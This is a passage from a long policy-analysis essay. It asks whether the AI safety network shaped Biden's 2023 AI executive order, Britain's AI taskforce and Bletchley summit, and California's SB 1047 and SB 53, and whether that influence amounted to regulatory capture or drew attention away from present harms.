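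The dates allow another explanation for the matches. By September, officials had been working on the order for months, and RAND may already have been advising them. Alstott could have been recommending to senators in public what he knew the White House was considering. In that case, the matches would show that he was close to the drafting, but not that his ideas had prevailed.

### What else went into the order

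White House officials described the origins of the order without mentioning RAND. In mid-2023, Diamond reported for CNN in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that ChatGPT had moved AI "from the margins to a central priority". In early April, an aide had asked the chatbot, in front of Biden, to turn a Supreme Court ruling about New Jersey and Delaware into a Bruce Springsteen song. Senior officials were soon meeting two or three times a week on AI, and several people credited Jeff Zients with speeding up the work. He had become chief of staff in February, at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT.

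Some of the people CNN interviewed had advised the White House before the measures of 2023. They thought its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was a good foundation but worried that the administration was not giving AI enough attention. A member of the government's AI advisory committee spoke of a "wake-up call" and said their answers would have been very different six months earlier. These comments strongly support the ChatGPT account of why the White House acted, because the advisers had been trying to get its attention before ChatGPT came out.

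Biden's worries were broader than RAND's. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" (Fortune, 2023). Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. He prioritised labelling AI-generated material, and wanted to protect older people from callers who imitate a relative. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. At Camp David, he and Reed watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Reed said gave Biden much more to worry about.

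The story suits the White House because it shows a curious president in charge, but it also fits the order's text. Section 4 requires work on watermarks and on detecting fake images, neither of which is on Alstott's list, and other parts of the order deal with workers, civil rights and visas for foreign specialists. The same article describes heavy pressure from labour and civil rights groups, who wanted the order to address harms that were already happening. The American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met officials.

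Former President Obama also had a part in the executive order. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), an ABC News report, says that Obama met AI executives, researchers and campaigners and passed on what he learned. An aide to Obama said that he raised bias and discrimination with the executives as well as national security. Zients called his advice "critical". The Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security led the work on national security recommendations. With so many contributors, several people can truthfully say that they helped to draft the order.

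The companies probably had more influence on section 4 than any of these people except the officials. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Zients, Reed, the commerce secretary and the president's science adviser were among the officials present (White House, 2023). Diamond reported that by June the administration and the companies were preparing commitments together. Seven companies announced the commitments on 21 July. They promised to let outsiders test their models before release, protect model weights, share information about risks with governments and one another, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

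The July commitments listed dangers to test for, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, a system's use of tools, and models that copy themselves. The order's interim list of test results covers nearly the same four subjects. This is a closer match than anything in Alstott's testimony, which does not mention self-replication. By October, large companies had already agreed to test for self-replication, which explains how an idea once peculiar to AI safety researchers came to seem ordinary enough for a presidential order. Some of those companies employed people from the safety network, so the network may have influenced the list through the companies.

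The rules on gene synthesis had a separate history. American health officials had published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and the executive order directed those drafting the rules to incorporate existing guidance where appropriate. Alstott's two recommendations therefore extended an old policy, though he may have helped to get that policy into an order about AI.

### Testing the RAND claim

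Political scientists use a method called process tracing for disputes like this. They work out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then look for it.

Some kinds of evidence prove more than others. If RAND influenced the order, its staff must have been in touch with the White House before officials finished the text. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because an explanation must pass it to remain possible. RAND passes, but so do Obama, the companies and the American Civil Liberties Union. A "smoking gun" would be much stronger evidence, such as a dated RAND draft with an unusual phrase or number that was in no earlier White House version but later appeared in the order. An explanation can be true even if nobody finds such a document.

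Cruz requested records that could show who supplied which words in the order. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* lists his five requests, which include information on every RAND meeting with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023 and all the documents RAND had given the government since January 2021. The resemblance between Alstott's testimony and the order is weaker evidence, and a short calculation shows how much weaker.

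Suppose that before comparing the two texts, a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that RAND's draft decided the content of the AI provisions in section 4. The reader thinks a match as close as the one Cruz describes would be 80 percent likely if the draft had decided the content, and still 30 percent likely if it had not, because other advisers were recommending similar things. These numbers are illustrative.

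Now imagine 200 such orders, 100 of them decided by a RAND draft and 100 not. The first group would produce 80 matches and the second 30. Of the 110 orders that match, RAND's draft decided 80, which is about 73 percent. So the match should raise the reader's confidence from 50 to 73 percent. The answer depends heavily on what the reader puts in:

| Confidence before the comparison | Chance of a match if RAND's draft decided the content | Chance of a match if it did not | Confidence afterwards |
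|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 91% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

In the last row, the match is no evidence of RAND's influence, because it would be just as likely without RAND. Most of the argument should therefore be about the third column. Someone who had read only Alstott's testimony might put 10 percent there, but would have to put in a much higher number after learning of the companies' commitments and the July paper with the same threshold.

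The second column also needs revising, because the match is only partial. If RAND's draft had decided the content, the missing safe harbour and the missing power to hold back models would be surprising. A fairer estimate might be a 50 percent chance of this partial match if RAND's draft decided the content and 40 percent if it did not. But RAND admits that it sent recommendations, so the reader might begin at 70 percent instead of 50. The result is 74 percent, almost the same as in the first example, but 20 points of the increase now come from RAND's admission and only four from the comparison of texts.

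Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. On the first set of numbers, a reader who treated Cruz's comparison and a later article repeating it as two independent matches would go from 50 to 88 percent, even though the article added no new evidence.

Even if we knew for certain who wrote a clause, we would not know what the order would have said without them. By June officials were planning executive orders and negotiating safety promises with the companies, and they would probably have written some rule on testing and reporting without RAND. RAND's work most likely affected the details: who had to report, above what size, and how firmly the order tied AI to the safety of DNA synthesis. These details mattered to the companies, but RAND probably did not cause the White House to issue an order or to include a section on security.

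The safety network also had routes to the White House other than RAND. Ben Buchanan, who had come from CSET, was still working on AI at the White House when Biden signed the executive order, and an official in that position can choose which outside drafts his colleagues read. Staff at the leading AI companies may have been another route, since some of them had learned to think about AI risk from people in the network. Evidence that RAND had little effect would therefore not show that the network as a whole had little effect.

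### How Britain came to host the summit

Press claims about Britain went further. Politico's October article states that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Its European edition had reported at length on the movement's influence over Sunak's plans the month before. The October article is plainly wrong about regulation, because Britain was setting up a team to test advanced AI, not regulating it. Whether people from the safety network dominated that team and whether they were the reason for it are separate questions.

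At the end of March 2023, a week after the pause letter, ministers published a plan for AI that created no new regulator and promised to encourage innovation. In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its main purpose was to help Britain build and use the new models, including in public services, and ministers compared it to the taskforce that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. The government was mostly worried about falling behind, though the announcement did include the word "safe".

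This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the safety network planned the British programme. If it had, the taskforce would probably have started with the job of examining dangerous models. Officials already knew about the concern, since Britain's 2021 strategy had mentioned AI that pursues the wrong goals, but in April 2023 they were still not spending money on it.

The taskforce's purpose changed within about two months. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The government's statement afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later Sunak announced the summit in Washington, and on 12 June he told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. On 18 June the government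 named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce.

The order of events gives the company leaders a strong claim to have shaped the measures. They raised the subject with the prime minister in person, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement six days later. Without their cooperation, there would also have been few advanced models to test. But the meeting is not conclusive evidence of their influence, because Sunak chose whom to invite and somebody in Downing Street must have thought that the risks belonged on the agenda.

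Ministers knew Hogarth's views on AI when they appointed him. In April he had published a long essay in the Financial Times warning about a race to build "God-like AI". He was an investor in Anthropic and many other AI companies, and had spent years writing an annual report on the field. His appointment is therefore better evidence that Downing Street already wanted a taskforce concerned with safety than that he persuaded it. Once in the job, though, he could shape the taskforce's work by deciding whom to hire and what to test.

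He had plenty of room to do so. By his own account, the department employed only one full-time specialist in the most advanced AI models when he arrived. The government renamed his group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Its early partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a group that tested whether models could act dangerously on their own. Both came from the safety network. Few organisations outside the companies had experience of such tests, so a government that wanted them quickly had few other groups to turn to. Allan Dafoe and Open Philanthropy had been preparing for this situation.

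The taskforce's advisory board was more mixed. Its seven members included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the organisation behind ARC Evals. But three others were responsible for national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Intelligence officials had their own reasons for wanting to know whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. The remaining two members were a senior doctor and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was helping to organise the summit.

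Sunak's aims best explain why Britain held a summit at all. The Associated Press article on Biden's order describes Sunak as hoping to make Britain a prominent centre of AI safety. He told the London conference that he wanted the country to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. Britain had no vote on the EU's AI law because it had left the EU, and it could not match American spending on AI. But it had Google DeepMind, good universities and a prime minister who liked technology. No other government had yet taken the lead on the safety of the most advanced AI.

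That motive would also have fit a summit with the same executives on another subject, such as AI in medicine. The company leaders and Sunak's advisers help explain why he chose catastrophic risk, and the safety network had been talking to both groups for years. The network plausibly influenced his choice indirectly, but that is far from dominating British policy.

The guests at Bletchley Park emphasized different aspects of AI safety. Harris used her visit to argue for a broader definition. Cruz's letter records that she called disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy and spoke of dangers to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. She also announced an American AI safety institute the day before the summit's final session. Several leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their next models before release, but the agreement was voluntary.

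Sunak then turned the taskforce into the permanent AI Safety Institute. Its first programme included tests for weapons-related abilities and loss of control, and research on AI's effects on society. The institute is the best British example of the safety network's influence, because specialists from the network supplied many of its methods and some of its staff. Without them, Sunak would probably still have had a £100 million taskforce and an international event with famous guests, but the taskforce might well have kept to the job the government announced in April, helping Britain build and use AI.

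## Whether the influence was capture, and whether it displaced other concerns

People from the safety network helped to write American rules and to staff a British institute. Trade unions, doctors and oil companies also try to shape policy, and democracies generally let them. Critics who allege capture make a more serious accusation, that the network turned policy away from the public interest and towards its own. Many of them also say it took up attention that Congress should have given to discrimination, privacy and jobs. Either claim could be true without the other, because good advice about pandemics can still take a Senate committee's time away from other issues, and bad advice may not.

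### What scholars mean by capture

Regulatory capture has a stricter meaning in scholarship than in most newspapers. Two Harvard professors, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the process by which an industry consistently directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They expect anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

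- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards a private one
- deliberate action by the private interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that a group had a motive to influence a rule, or benefited from it, does not prove capture, because almost every rule benefits someone. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view. The letter shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the prediction came true. Politico's account of the Horizon fellows has a similar gap between what a funder hoped for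 and what a senator did.

Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak if the public still benefits from the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. Older theories of capture focused on established firms that wanted strict rules to keep competitors out, but much of the concern in recent decades has been about firms that get rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture".

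Open Philanthropy doesn't sell AI, so the usual definition of capture fits it badly. But Carpenter and Moss allow that other interests can capture policy, including activists who value safety more than the public does. Critics of the safety network could use this broader definition without having to prove a financial motive.

Showing capture would still require a standard for the public interest. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking at the laws Congress has passed and asking whether special interests have pulled policy away from them, but in 2023 there was hardly any American law on advanced AI to use as a baseline. A second standard is public opinion, which is mixed. Most voters in one poll wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but people in surveys worry more about immediate harms. A third standard is expected welfare. Someone who puts the chance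 of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent will think a reporting rule for a few rich companies is clearly worthwhile, while someone who thinks the danger is science fiction will think it wastes officials' time. The accusation of capture therefore depends largely on the older disagreement about how big the risk is.

### Friends, experts and turtle hunters

Money is only one way to capture a regulator. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) writes that many American bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis sincerely believed that what the banks wanted was good for the country. He explains that regulators tend to trust people they see as members of their own group, people of high status, and people they know socially. He describes a visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive mistook an employee of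 the bank's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Status in one field can give people influence in another. Kwak mentions a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others on public affairs, although hunting turtles doesn't teach anyone how to govern. Geoffrey Hinton's knowledge of neural networks is far more relevant to AI risk. But knowing how a model works doesn't make someone an expert in licensing law, and a chief executive's fame isn't evidence of expertise in either subject.

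The safety network had all three kinds of connection. Some officials had worked at the think tanks that advised them, famous scientists signed the extinction statement, and leading figures at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic were friends or relatives. Yet Kwak admits that cultural capture is extremely hard to prove. He wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hardest part of his research was telling it apart from ordinary ideology, in which officials act on their own views. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them.

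Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as other kinds of capture. Whoever benefited must have set out to shape how officials think, and the result must have harmed the public. The evidence of Open Philanthropy's intent is unusually good, because it published its plan to train people and support institutions that would advise governments. The private benefit and the public harm are much harder to establish. What the AI companies stand to gain is obvious, but their intent is harder to show because they mostly lobby in private.

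*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews that Kevin Wei held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and others who had watched that lobbying. Most did not believe that the companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. The majority feared that capture would bring weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply" to an industry with billion-dollar training runs.

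Wei was a fellow at RAND at the time, and the study covers only corporate influence. The interviews are useful evidence of what the companies wanted, but they can't be used to rule out capture by the safety network's donors and institutes, because the interviewers didn't ask about them.

### Would licences have protected the leaders?

Deborah Raji's argument about licensing is a classic case of the older theory. She told Politico that only a few companies could meet the requirements for a licence, so a licensing law "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further." Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on companies with vast resources but not on start-ups, giving start-ups an advantage.

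Whether Raji is right depends on who needs a licence. Suppose complying costs any company $10 million a year. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, and a company with $20 million would spend half. If every company in the industry needed a licence, Raji would be right. If only companies that train very large models needed one, the small company would pay nothing until it tried to build such a model. By then it would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips and electricity, and another $10 million would seldom stop it.

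However, a licence requires permission as well as money. An official can refuse it or take a year to decide, and a start-up that has to raise new money every eighteen months may not survive the wait. An established company has lawyers, a record with the regulator and other products to sell in the meantime. Levine's reply does not address this. A start-up that stays below the threshold avoids the rules by staying out of the market for the best models, which is the market Raji was worried about.

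The network did promote licensing. Jeff Alstott had a private plan for it, and *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Jason Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had received an Open Philanthropy grant for his work in 2020, also came to favour it. But Congress passed no licensing law, so the network can't have caused a shift in policy on licensing. The reporting duty in Biden's order did become policy, but it gave the leading companies little protection, since no publicly known general-purpose model was large enough to trigger it.

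### What the companies did in California

A California bill soon gave a better indication of how the companies saw their interests. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models whose sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. If leading companies expected such rules to protect them from competition, they should have welcomed the bill.

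OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that rules on frontier AI models should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for major changes and got some of them, including the removal of a new state agency and of most penalties for carelessness that had not yet caused harm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and many start-up founders opposed it because they feared it would harm open models and small developers.

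Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his reasons was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder bill from Wiener, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
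| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a version | Publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | None |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
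| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed |

Neither bill required a licence, so they were not a direct test of Raji's prediction. A company might welcome a licence that kept rivals out and still fight a law that let the state sue it after a disaster. But OpenAI's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that it used fears of catastrophe to obtain regulation. Altman recommended licences to the Senate when no bill was close to passing, and the company then opposed a bill that did not even include them.

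Anthropic fits the critics' theory better. It had published its own safety policy in 2023, so a law that made every large developer publish one would require little change from it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because competitors would then have to meet the same standard. Anthropic's leaders may also have believed the law would make people safer. Either motive would have led Anthropic to support the law, so its support doesn't show which one mattered.

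In California, the evidence is stronger for corrosive capture. The second bill omitted the first's audits, shutdown requirement and duty of care, as the industry had wanted. Lobbying was not the only cause, because an expert panel appointed by Newsom had also recommended an approach based mainly on transparency. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a survey of public positions posted on LessWrong, records support among leading companies for a federal law that would override state AI laws, even without adequate federal rules to replace them. Anthropic had publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that June. The survey's author thought SB 53 was too weak to make much difference, though experts the author trusted were more hopeful.

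Accusations of capture can themselves be a lobbying tool. Another LessWrong post, *Reverse regulatory capture*, describes companies that complain of capture to block rules they dislike. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some corporate critics, citing statements by Andreessen Horowitz and others. Raji differs from these critics because she wanted Congress to regulate the companies more.

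### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is the most concrete private interest in the story. He invested in 2021, while Open Philanthropy was paying for advice on AI policy. By 2025 the stake was reportedly worth about $500 million. That year, according to the Washington Examiner, he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

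Personal greed was never a convincing explanation. Even at its 2025 value, the stake was less than 3 percent of the nearly $19 billion fortune Politico had reported two years earlier, and he had already promised to give any profit away. The transfer made that promise much harder to break, but it came two years after the main events of 2023, so it cannot settle what his interests were then. The charity still gains when Anthropic does. A rule that raised the company's value by a tenth would give the charity another $50 million to spend. Selling the shares would have removed this conflict.

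Moskovitz also told Politico that he had invested for the same reason he gave to charity, to promote safety as transformative AI came to market. By his own account, then, the investment was partly an attempt at influence, which gives people who distrust his judgement no reason to feel reassured.

Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that borrowed specialists were shaping federal policy to benefit their funders, and that large AI companies were advancing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. The Examiner applied the argument to the chip controls, which Ben Buchanan, who came from CSET, had helped design. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls, which may well benefit the company because they hold back its Chinese rivals.

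Anthropic's interests are very unlikely to have motivated the export controls, although the company benefited from them. CSET's researchers were recommending export controls by 2020, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. The controls also hurt Nvidia and other chipmakers, which are at least as much a part of "the industry" as a new AI laboratory.

### Lobbyists, fellows and Eric Schmidt

How powerful the network looks depends on what one compares it with. Its grants to RAND in the spring of 2023 came to $15.5 million, while OpenAI reported about $260,000 in federal lobbying for that whole year. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. By these figures, the charity spent far more than the company it supposedly served spent on federal lobbying.

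The established technology companies were bigger lobbyists. Meta alone reported more than $19 million of federal lobbying in 2023, although that covered every subject it lobbied on, not just AI. Disclosure rules also leave out most of what companies spend on advertising, research grants and trade associations. Most of Open Philanthropy's $336 million went to researchers who never met a legislator. Neither figure is a good measure of spending to persuade the government about AI.

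The comparison is clearer in headcounts, since companies had far more lobbyists working on AI than Horizon had fellows. According to figures that Wei and colleagues quote, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. In Brussels, 77 percent of the registered meetings that senior Commission officials held about AI that year were with industry. Horizon had placed little more than a dozen AI fellows by October. A fellow can do more than a lobbyist, though, because fellows work inside the office full time and many lobbyists spend only part of their time on AI.

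The companies also hired from the offices they wanted to reach. An expert told Wei that a top aide to Chuck Schumer had gone to work on public policy for Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, Cédric O, a former government minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied to soften the EU's AI law.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one Eric Schmidt built. Winters (2022) described Schmidt's network in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. Schmidt's charity had indirectly paid the salary of the chief of staff at the White House science office while he worked there, and had similar arrangements for other staff. The office's lawyers urged one staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that the charity funded.

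Schmidt also chaired the national commission on AI, alongside executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. The commission resisted open meetings until a court ordered them. It then recommended large increases in federal spending on AI and claimed on Twitter to have inspired "hundreds of bills". Schmidt had invested in several companies that might benefit, including Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military.

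Schmidt's methods were much the same as Open Philanthropy's, and in both cases a donor paid people who worked on policy in which the donor had a stake. But Schmidt's policies stood to bring money to industries he had invested in, whereas Open Philanthropy's mostly stood to impose costs on a company Moskovitz had invested in. The argument that private interest was involved is therefore stronger for Schmidt, though Winters does not show that profit was Schmidt's aim either. Both donors were filling the same gap in government expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn for advice to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests.

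### The charge from people who fear superintelligence

By late 2026 some of the harshest criticism came from people who agreed that advanced AI might kill everyone but thought AI companies had captured the movement. Williams, in the magazine AI Frontiers, wanted "humanists" to take the lead from effective altruists. Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement, warned in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Hendrycks's centre had once depended partly on Open Philanthropy's money, so his criticism came from inside the old safety network.

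Kwak's theory helps explain the complaint. A campaigner who has friends at Anthropic and sees its staff as allies may find it hard to call for the company to close. Money adds to the difficulty. Émile Torres called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted that its stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars (*Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, 2026). eNCA reported that Amodei denies any link, but the listing would still enrich shareholders who fund AI safety.

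Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the related accusation that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If so, people who want grants will have little reason to criticise the donors' investments.

A movement captured by AI companies would be expected to go easy on them. The record is mixed. Groups from the network sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Anthropic at first wanted to weaken. Coefficient Giving also supports researchers who investigated OpenAI's security failures. But much of the network accepted SB 53, which a company could satisfy largely by publishing its plans, and few of the network's established institutes have asked for a ban on superintelligence. They might believe that a ban would fail or backfire. Coefficient Giving had such doubts in 2020, before it had any connection with Anthropic, so closeness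 to the company cannot be the whole explanation.

### Whether one fear drives out another

The displacement claim is that speculative AI risks drew attention away from present harms. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would look at AI once and then move on, so time spent on rogue superintelligence would leave less for biased hiring software. Raji told Politico that the concentration on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". *Nature* made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk.

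Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

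In experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. The title of the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* suggests that one worry increases the other, but the experiments do not show this.

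This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't make the public forget about discrimination, but it is much weaker evidence about Congress. A survey participant can be very concerned about every risk on the list, because concern about one doesn't require less concern about another. A committee with ten days for hearings that spends three on catastrophe has only seven left for other subjects. Fear of catastrophe might also persuade the committee to hold fifteen days of hearings, in which case the other subjects could have twelve. Displacement therefore depends on whether the total grows, and a survey of the public doesn't measure that.

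*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised them least, in every demographic group. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best. If legislators had simply followed voters, they would have spent most of their time on those risks.

### What the Senate and the White House found time for

The Senate's AI Insight Forums provide a rough measure of legislators' attention. Schumer and three colleagues chose these subjects for 2023:

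| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening discussion |
| 24 October | Innovation |
| 1 November | Workforce |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health care |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright |
| 6 December | Catastrophic risk |
| 6 December | National security |

Five of the nine forums were mainly about the kinds of harm that Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to discuss, and one was about catastrophe. Raji attended the opening forum, as did leaders of trade unions and civil rights groups. The forums' subjects are imperfect evidence of influence, since a guest could bring up extinction at any of them, and attending a forum doesn't necessarily mean influencing a bill. But if a network had taken over the Senate's agenda, catastrophe would presumably have been the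 subject of more than one forum.

Biden's order divides in a similar way, with half of its eight principles covering workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights. The safety and security section is the longest, though much of it concerns subjects such as fake images and power grids. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that government documents on AI very commonly include large sections on AI ethics, which they say has had unusual success for a new technology issue. Siméon Campos runs an organisation that works on AI risk, so he has some stake in this conclusion, but the order supports it.

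A critic could answer that the number of sections matters less than what they require. The safety section put a legal duty on private companies, while the civil rights section mostly told agencies to issue guidance, coordinate enforcement and write reports. The Labor Department's principles for employers were voluntary. Workers rejected by a hiring algorithm gained no new right to sue.

The order did lead to one strong rule on civil rights. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI systems that affected people's rights, watch for discrimination, and stop using any that did not comply by December, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. This followed the approach of the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Without Congress, Biden could give civil rights advocates binding limits on the government's own AI and give people worried about catastrophe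 a reporting rule for companies, but he had no comparable power to give private employees or tenants new rights.

Congress had failed to create such rights before anyone could blame the safety network. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that included limits on discriminatory algorithms. The full House never voted on it, partly because California's leaders objected that it would override their state's stronger law. In May 2024 Schumer's group published its plan for AI legislation, which most prominently called for $32 billion a year in research spending. Civil rights groups complained that the plan did too little about bias and gave too much to industry. The attention that bias lost had gone mainly to innovation and competition with China, which the companies had been urging Congress to focus on all along.

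## What survived after 2023

The three accounts imply different outcomes for the years after 2023, when attention shifted elsewhere and governments changed. If the groundwork account is right, trained people and working institutions should have outlasted the governments that first used them. If the capture account is right, policy should have kept serving the people who paid for it. If the ChatGPT account is right, interest should have fallen until something else startled politicians.

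### One item in a list of 78

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. The reasons given at the top of the list concern diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and regulation in general, and do not mention AI.

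The requirement that companies report their largest models, the best-known American measure of 2023, ended with the order after less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but never finished it.

The revocation of Biden's AI executive order is good evidence that the safety network had little influence over the Republican Party in January 2025, but much weaker evidence about its influence over Biden's White House in 2023. It is a problem for the capture account because a network that had captured Washington should have been able to protect its main achievement, or to get Congress to write it into law beforehand. But a change of president can undo captured policy too, just as a coal company might control an agency for four years and lose that control after one election.

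The groundwork account is also weaker, because Open Philanthropy had wanted to build things that would last, and an executive order is one of the easiest kinds of policy to reverse.

### Two institutes, two fates

The American AI Safety Institute survived the change of president under another name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security measures. The centre would be the industry's main contact in government and test models under voluntary agreements. It would also evaluate rival countries' AI and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

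CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list left out only one of the three examples of serious risk in Biden's order, AI that evades human control, which was the one most distinctive of the safety community.

Under Biden, the institute set up a taskforce of specialists from six departments and agencies to test AI models for dangers to national security. The taskforce had grown to include more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

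By then the centre itself was struggling. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a director who was hired and fired within days in April and a successor who resigned after a few months. The centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its test results, and had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference, though others thought the connection might bring the centre more money. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

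The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025 under the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's. It kept working on the control of AI, and that July it launched an international research programme on making advanced systems behave as intended, with Anthropic and Amazon among the partners. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access that year to Anthropic's Mythos models. They were writing in July 2026, just after Andy Burnham became Britain's second prime minister since Sunak. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI at the time, so the praise comes from inside the network, but the institute's access and budget are easier to check than its reputation.

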